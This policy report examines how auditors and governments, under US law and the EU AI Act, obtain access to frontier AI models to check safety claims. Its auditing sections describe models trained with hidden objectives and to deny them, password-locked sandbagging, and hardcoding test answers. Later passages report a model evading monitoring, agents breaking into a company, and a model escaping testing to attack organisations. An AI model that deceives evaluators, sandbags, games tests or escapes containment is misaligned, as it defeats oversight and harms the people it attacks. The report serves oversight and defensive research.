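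There are good reasons not to turn these figures into rules. The probes were small, with at most 200,000 parameters, and better methods might get more out of the same access. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks took only five inputs. The language models were open ones, much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, and the lies came from a benchmark. The contour plots show the best of the 64 runs on the test set, which overstates performance. The study also did not test access to weights, training data or documents, so its finding of diminishing returns applies to hidden layers and is little evidence about the other items a reviewer might request.

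These results partly support Casper et al.'s general argument. An auditor could not detect a substituted response from predictions alone, however much data or compute it had. But the argument does not justify requesting access to everything. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit in lie detection, and the fairness audit barely needed the model's internals.

### Games with planted secrets

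Researchers can also compare levels of access by giving a model a hidden objective and seeing who can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it instead of doing what its developers wanted (reward hacking), and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

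*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded and the team limited to an API did not. This supports deeper access, but the evidence comes from one model and four teams. Because the comparison combines access to weights with access to training data, it cannot show which a reviewer should ask for first.

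Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger, repeatable test. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and then made ten guesses about what had been planted. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

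The agent often had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool for reading activations pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found signs of the same problem in audits of medical models with planted biases. Black-box querying in those audits tended to be less successful on models that stated their bias less often (a correlation of 0.79).

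I would not read AuditBench as proof that access to internals is useless for finding hidden aims.

The investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same readouts. The planted behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that emerged over a long training run. The successful "black-box" tools relied on controls that an ordinary chat window lacks, such as making the model write the user's next message or begin its reply with words the auditor chose. A reviewer who plans to use these tools should ask for those controls by name.

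For dangerous abilities, the closest equivalent is a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. With permission to train the models and another 80 hours, it classified two of the five correctly.

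The score measures whether the team could identify sandbaggers, so it may understate how useful deep access is for reviewing an inability claim. That reviewer has the easier task of finding out what the model can do, whatever the reason for its low scores. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which confused the team but would not mislead someone measuring ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a planted password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without having been set up to do so.

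OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without being detected. There is therefore a fairly strong case for regulators to ask for fine-tuning access before access to activations when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### From single claims to levels of assurance

Checking claims one at a time can miss important risks because the developer chose the claims. Every claim about the flagship product may be true while the company runs a riskier model internally with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit as a whole can support and what access each level requires.

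| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with chain of thought, output probabilities and filters that auditors can switch off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment |
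| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, some training data, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, training data, detailed records of computing use, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
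| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

For safety cases, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. Auditors at AAL-1 take most of what the company tells them on trust, while those at AAL-2 read the safety case itself, verify most or all of it, and repeat a sample of the company's tests. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

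They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain, but the sums are small for a leading AI company. Expertise and technology are harder to obtain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

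The levels are less useful for deciding what access to request for a particular claim. Checking a fairness statistic does not require white-box access to every model, and an AAL-1 audit could not test a claim about what training rewarded. A reviewer can use both methods by choosing access for each claim and then checking which systems and decisions no claim covers.

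## Powers of the US federal government to compel access

No US federal agency has an express power to inspect a frontier model for safety. Congress and several agencies have general powers to demand information from companies. These powers cover much of the information about a model, including internal documents, test results and staff testimony, but it is less clear that they cover the model itself.

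### Subpoenas, orders and surveys

| Power | Who holds it | What it reaches | What triggers it | If the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional subpoena | Committees of the House and Senate | Documents and testimony | An inquiry with a legislative purpose | Prosecution for contempt, if the Justice Department agrees, or a civil suit |
| Section 6(b) order | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Written reports and answers, in practice with documents | A vote of the commission, with no suspicion of wrongdoing needed | Court order and daily fines |
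| Civil investigative demand | FTC | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony | An investigation of possible deception, unfair practices or antitrust violations | Court order, then contempt |
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The president, who has delegated industry surveys to the Commerce Department | Reports, records and testimony; inspection of premises and property | A need to administer or enforce the Act, including studies of the industrial base | Court order; up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine |

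Congressional committees can investigate the widest range of subjects. The Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may not expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure, but a committee considering AI legislation would have little trouble showing a proper purpose. Enforcement is weaker, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute for contempt and civil suits can outlast the Congress that brought them. The department prosecuted Steve Bannon for defying the House's January 6 committee but declined to prosecute Mark Meadows.

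Giving trade secrets to a congressional committee also risks their disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, but a committee can publish what it obtains, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in a hearing. A developer would therefore have good reason to negotiate how committee staff view sensitive documents.

The FTC has used both powers on AI companies. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about its training data, its models' false statements about people, and a data breach. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It used section 6(b) again in September 2025 to ask seven companies how they tested chatbots for harm to children.

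Section 6(b) suits a general study of how companies build and review safety cases, because the FTC can use it without suspecting any company of wrongdoing. When the FTC suspects a company of deception, it can issue a civil investigative demand. For example, if a developer told customers that its safeguards had passed tests they had in fact failed, the FTC could investigate the statement as deceptive and demand the test records. It would find it harder to investigate a developer that had made no public claim and ran a dangerous model internally.

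None of these laws mentions model weights. A file of weights is electronically stored information, so an agency could plausibly demand one, but the developer would object that the request was excessive and that a leak could not be undone. The agency would learn very little from reading the file. To test the model, officials would need working software and computing power, or the company's help in running it, and a power to collect documents does not clearly oblige the company to provide that help.

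### The Defense Production Act

Presidents have come closest to compulsory AI oversight by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets them steer private industry for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I allows the president to make companies accept and prioritise government contracts, Title III provides for loans and purchases to expand production, and Title VII contains general provisions. Title VII includes Section 705, which grants the power to gather information.

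The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordinarily uses this power to survey manufacturers. One survey that Newsroom America filed under the Act in November 2026 will ask roughly 500 manufacturers what is hindering additive manufacturing (3D printing) for defence.

In October 2023 President Biden applied the Act to AI through Executive Order 14110. He directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies had to describe their training and security, state who owned and held the weights, and report the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

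BIS ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule. The rule would have required companies above the threshold to notify BIS every quarter of any such training planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

The order required information about models but not access to them. BIS would have received a company's red-team results without any right to repeat the tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule, so no court tested its legal basis.

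The question came up again in spring 2026, when the Trump administration considered demanding early access to models with strong hacking abilities. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the president cannot make developers submit to such vetting. They quickly dismiss two other laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably not accept such a broad reading of either.

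Ball and Frazier conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the Defense Production Act. Title I covers contracts and Title III covers incentives, which leaves Title VII. They read Title VII's information power as a modest administrative aid, meant for finding weak points in supply chains. Vetting a commercial model has little direct connection to a particular defence effort or industrial shortage.

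The argument against using section 705 of the Defense Production Act is stronger for compulsory vetting than for a demand for information. Section 705 expressly covers studies of American industry's capacity to support national defence, and the government could reasonably say that frontier AI now belongs in such a study. The section also mentions inspection of property, which a lawyer might try to stretch to cover model weights. But nothing in it lets the government delay a release until officials have finished their review. Courts have also been less willing to accept broad readings of statutes since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

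The Act may expire before the question is settled. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let it lapse from October to November 2025. Congress has since extended it for a few months at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It is part of a stopgap funding law, which GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports took effect in early September.

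The power to demand information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act will lapse with most of the Act unless Congress extends it by 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent provisions, and section 705 is not among them. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to September 2031, but in mid-August the Senate still had no matching bill.

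### Voluntary testing under pressure

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which cannot subpoena developers or fine those that decline to take part. An agreement can provide more useful access than a subpoena would, because the company's engineers help set up the tests, but the developer can stop cooperating.

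Ball and Frazier wanted to build on these agreements. A developer would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If tests showed that the model threatened important computer systems, CAISI would alert the federal cybersecurity agency. That agency could pay for help for likely victims once it judged a serious incident imminent. Ball and Frazier expected developers to cooperate, partly to avoid blame for an attack that followed an untested release and partly to avoid a mandatory scheme.

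Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 took a similar approach. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, focused on hacking and other national security risks. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted on 30 June. That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress, and that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but HSF Kramer also doubts that the review is voluntary.

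The evidence that the government applied pressure is fairly strong, since OpenAI publicly said it limited the release at the government's request. There is less evidence that the government was punishing a refusal to take part, because according to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had already given officials a preview of its model and worked with them on the risks. Developers may have learned that cooperation is wise, but not that it guarantees a release.

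This pressure can produce access that no statute requires. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) noted in May that the administration was also using federal contracts to influence developers. The administration reportedly finished the rules for the voluntary review in early August but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell which versions of a model officials may see or what happens when a company refuses.

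### What the Constitution allows

An agency can usually demand documents without first proving that anything is wrong. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier court decree. The Supreme Court upheld the order and ruled that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must be reasonably definite, and the information must be relevant.

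This standard suits safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer. The difficult condition to meet for AI is authority, because Congress must give an agency authority over frontier AI safety before it can ask for assurance about it.

Regulators generally need a warrant to enter a company's premises without its consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed one, but made such warrants easy to get. An inspector doesn't have to suspect a violation, and can instead show that the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

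*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) applied similar reasoning to records. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they risked punishment for refusing it.

Inspectors may sometimes enter businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant. The *Patel* majority said the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has no comparable history of inspection. But the majority also stressed that hotels pose no clear and significant risk to the public, and the government could argue that a model able to attack computer networks does. If that argument failed, the government could still seek the easily obtained warrant described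 in *Barlow's*. The Fourth Amendment would therefore probably not prevent Congress from creating an inspection power, but the law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it let developers object to a judge before they had to comply.

The government may have to pay when it takes trade secrets, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that they can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

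Whether the Environmental Protection Agency had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on the law in force when the company submitted them. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the statute specified how the agency might use companies' data, so a company that still submitted data in return for permission to sell its pesticide had no takings claim.

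A law that clearly stated who would see model weights, and why, would therefore be legally safer than one that promised secrecy if the government later broke that promise. It might still be open to challenge under *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In that case, the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit that could justify taking part of the crop, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. Developers would presumably argue that the same reasoning protects their models. But the dispute matters most when the government discloses a secret or gives it to a competitor, because a confidential inspection that leaves the weights where they are takes much less from the company.

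The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company write. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California laws because it thought they probably compelled companies to give opinions on contested subjects. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they treated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

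A developer ordered to write a safety case could cite these decisions against the order, especially if it had to publish the safety case. The government would reply that a measured success rate on a weapons test is a fact about a product, and that it has more freedom to make companies disclose such facts. Demanding documents that the company has already written avoids most of this dispute.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. It does not stop an agency from collecting trade secrets. It also does not automatically cover every outside expert, so an agency that brings in contractors needs to bind them to confidentiality by contract.

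The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. Weights and unpublished red-team results should pass this test, but results published in a system card would not. Another exemption covers records that a separate statute requires agencies to withhold, which is why AI bills often include their own secrecy clause.

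### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. The bill would give two kinds of private reviewer a right of access that no one has under current federal law.

| | Compliance auditor, section 4(c) | Licensed verifier, section 5(e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years |
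| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | All materials, records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Limits the developer may set | Confidentiality and security rules, including review on its premises | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
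| Maximum penalty for refusing access | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The extent of a reviewer's access would depend on what counts as "reasonably necessary". A compliance auditor checking whether a company held the meetings its framework required would need minutes and interviews. A licensed verifier assessing whether a model might have hidden aims could argue for access to training logs, activations and versions of the model from before safeguards were added. The term "systems" is broad enough to include weights, but the bill does not explicitly include them.

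It also provides no quick way to settle a dispute over access. A verifier must describe any material limitation in its report and can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties or an order to comply. Fines might build up daily while a developer argued in court, and the developer could compare its position to that of the hotel owners in *Patel*. Using private verifiers would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment, because the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railways under federal rules in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by pausing the fines during a prompt court challenge.

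The government's own access would be narrower. A verifier would send each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, and the developer could not ask for changes first. Under section 5(n), the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also ask the developer or the verifier for the unredacted report and its "supporting materials", which the bill does not define. Test transcripts and interview notes would surely qualify, but a developer could argue that weights examined on its own servers do not.

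Section 5(n) is also missing from the bill's list of violations that carry a fine, perhaps by mistake, although the Attorney General could still seek a court order. The bill is also unclear about which version of the compliance audits the Under Secretary can get. One clause provides a redacted copy on request, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

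If the Under Secretary doubted a finding, they could order an extra assessment under section 5(h). The assessment could reproduce earlier results, check whether the company had fixed a problem, or follow up an incident. A verifier would carry it out, and the bill gives officials no express power to enter a laboratory, run a model or inspect its weights.

This is a serious weakness in an emergency. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. Before making its final finding, the department would have to apply any methods the Secretary had published for judging such a risk. It would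 also have to show adequate evidence at a hearing.

Without inspection powers, the department would have to get that evidence from verifiers, incident reports or voluntary testing by CAISI. It would have fewer sources on smaller developers, because only the largest would have a licensed verifier, yet emergency orders could apply to any company that had trained a model above 10^26 operations. The Secretary might try to get access indirectly by suspending a model until the developer demonstrated that a specified safeguard worked, but such an order would come only after the Secretary had already decided that the danger was imminent.

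The bill's secrecy clause also has gaps. Section 5(r) exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from freedom-of-information requests when they are disclosed to the Under Secretary, but it does not mention copies given to the Attorney General or papers submitted under section 4. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on the general exemptions.

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers, including transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The ban expressly includes requirements to give reviewers access to models, weights, training data, source code and evaluation results. No other part of the bill mentions reviewers' access to weights or training data by name. States could not create their own right to inspect weights, but they would keep their general laws, and their attorneys general could choose to receive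 reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, verifiers might not begin work until 2028. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable licence was issued, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier.

### Rival bills and the new Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much more direct access in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, provide the code, training data, weights and details of training. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway.

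This would remove most of the doubt about whether officials could test a model themselves. It would also require the department to hire people who can run such tests, and might leave it holding copies of the world's most valuable weights. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this burden by relying on private verifiers, but officials would then depend on the judgement of a firm that the developer chose, subject to licensing and conflict-of-interest rules.

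Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Limits on the government's access would therefore matter even more under Anthropic's draft, because the government would need good evidence before it could act. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

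Neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, so they will choose the committee chairs who decide which bills get a hearing. A new law would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

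Congress can issue subpoenas without a new law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the incoming majority to use them on AI. The first compelled disclosures of 2027 may therefore go to congressional committees.

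## Powers of the European Commission to demand documents and models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the express power to order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide access to the model for testing. US agencies lack this express power. By early December the Commission had sent many demands for information but had not announced an order for access to a model.

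Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a model on the EU market is a "provider", wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

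The Act does not use the term "safety case". The nearest equivalent is the Model Report, in which signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explain to the AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. A reviewer at the AI Office would probably start from this report and use the powers below to check it.

### Documents, then the model, then corrective measures

| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
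| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and further information | It needs the information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel has made a justified request |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code | The information from Article 91 was not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
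| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk also needs serious concerns arising from an Article 92 evaluation |

To check compliance, the Commission must request information before it requests access to the model. It can skip that step when investigating a systemic risk, typically after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert. Before access is requested for either purpose, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

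The Commission cannot order a provider to reduce a systemic risk unless it has first evaluated the model. Oddly, the Act does not set the same condition for the harsher step of withdrawing a model, although a court would still expect withdrawal to be proportionate.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of the three steps. Under Article 93, the provider of a systemic-risk model may use this dialogue to offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases. This process could produce quick results, but the commitments would be hard to judge if nobody outside the company had tested the model.

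Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access, as Cornelißen (2026) also reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these two offences, 1% or €7.5 million, but this seems to be a mistake, because the figures match those in a different article, which covers false answers to national authorities.

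The fine for refusing access can therefore be as large as the fine for the breach that access would have exposed. A company might still refuse if it expected the tests to lead to a recall. The Commission has no express power under these articles to enter the company's premises and take what it needs. It has more power over an AI system, such as a chatbot, that a company builds on its own model. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the AI Office can then act as a market surveillance authority, with powers that include inspecting sites.

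### What counts as access

The Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" left unclear whether the Commission could ask for model weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) largely settles the question. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's powers did.

Article 2 requires access to suit the aims of the evaluation. Depending on those aims, it can include:

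- an API, or internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model
- every level of access that the provider gives its employees.

The power to inspect and change the system's state would presumably cover reading and altering activations, which Charnock and colleagues place in their deepest access level. The reference to employees is broader still. Few people at a large developer can see everything, but the Commission can ask for the access that safety researchers, security engineers and server administrators each have, if the evaluation requires it.

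Each access order must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds. Without them, a provider could delay a review by responding slowly, even if it refused nothing. An evaluator who needed 30,000 answers would wait three weeks at one answer a minute. The provider must also remove any other constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

The list does not mention training data, checkpoints or pre-safeguard versions. The Commission could argue that the provider's employees use such versions every day, or that Article 2 entitles it to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation. A provider might answer that an earlier checkpoint is a different model. If the Commission named the versions it wants in the access order, the two sides could at least have this dispute before testing starts.

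Article 2 also lets the Commission make a provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's access. Uuk (2026) supported this rule in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. He argued that a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

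Companies also use logs to detect theft of their weights, so giving an outsider unlogged access to them creates a security risk. The regulation allows the Commission to switch off logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission could keep its own record, but the regulation does not require it to.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts under Articles 3 and 4. It can choose them through an open call or public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

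Many people who can evaluate frontier models, including those at METR and Apollo Research, would have contracts to declare. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not automatically exclude anyone who has one. That seems sensible while experienced evaluators are scarce, though a provider could readily cite an expert's contracts to challenge unfavourable findings. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

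Article 5 allows the Commission to order access and use its other investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law, the Commission can also keep a model off the market in the meantime. Under Article 10, a request for access restarts the five-year limit for imposing a fine, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

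A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file, but its employees cannot. The experts could use the file to check how the Commission tested the model.

### Secrecy

Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure what they receive, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete will complicate safety reviews, because a reviewer may want to keep a model's test results, or the model itself, to compare with later versions. The Act does not specify how long such a need can last.

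The European Commission's regulation extends these duties to outside experts. The Commission must assess the experts' security arrangements before appointing them. Once it opens proceedings for a fine, it can require companies to mark the secrets in their documents and justify each claim of secrecy. If a company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose confidential material when there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must warn the company at least a week beforehand.

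The secrecy rules protect documents better than weights. They give the company a remedy against an official who leaks a memo, but no remedy would recover leaked weights. The regulation lets the Commission request access to weights but does not specify whether a copy should ever leave the developer's servers.

### What changed after the draft

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and received Uuk's comments in April. He welcomed the access powers because he thought they would prevent long legal battles, and they survived into the final text. His requests for additions had much less success:

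| Request | Final regulation |
| --- | --- |
| Make experts declare their interests | Requires a declaration, which he had complained was missing from the draft |
| Dismiss experts who lose their independence | Allows the Commission to dismiss them but does not oblige it to |
| Bar experts from joining a provider for 12 months afterwards | No such rule |
| Allow interim measures after proceedings have opened, and confirm that they cover models already on sale | Provides for them only before proceedings open; does not mention models already on sale |
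| Keep the identity of complainants confidential | No express rule |
| Set out the grounds, procedure and maximum for periodic penalty payments | Mentions these payments only in the rules on time limits |
| Publish summaries of evaluations and let civil society submit evidence | Neither |
| Give evaluators enough time for complex models | No minimum period |
| Cover versions of a model both with and without safeguards | Names neither |

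For safety cases, the most important gaps are that the rules set no minimum access period and do not address model versions without safeguards. Eliciting capabilities to test a claim that a model cannot do something takes time and usually requires a version that does not refuse. The Commission can still include a minimum period and access to such a version in each order, but it will have to defend that choice every time. Because the rules do not require summaries to be published, outsiders may not learn which version the evaluators tested or how long they had.

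### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

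The title appears to come from EU competition law, where a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely but not for ignoring it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send another request to a company that does not answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

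Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Asking about outside evaluators is efficient for a small regulator, which can learn from the answers where to rely on other people's tests. Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many of them had published little or nothing about their training data.

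Virkkunen said that some developers did not receive these requests because the Commission was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, soon came under more pressure because of incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Cornelißen reports that a Commission spokesman said publicly on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

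In October, Virkkunen confirmed the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent the formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

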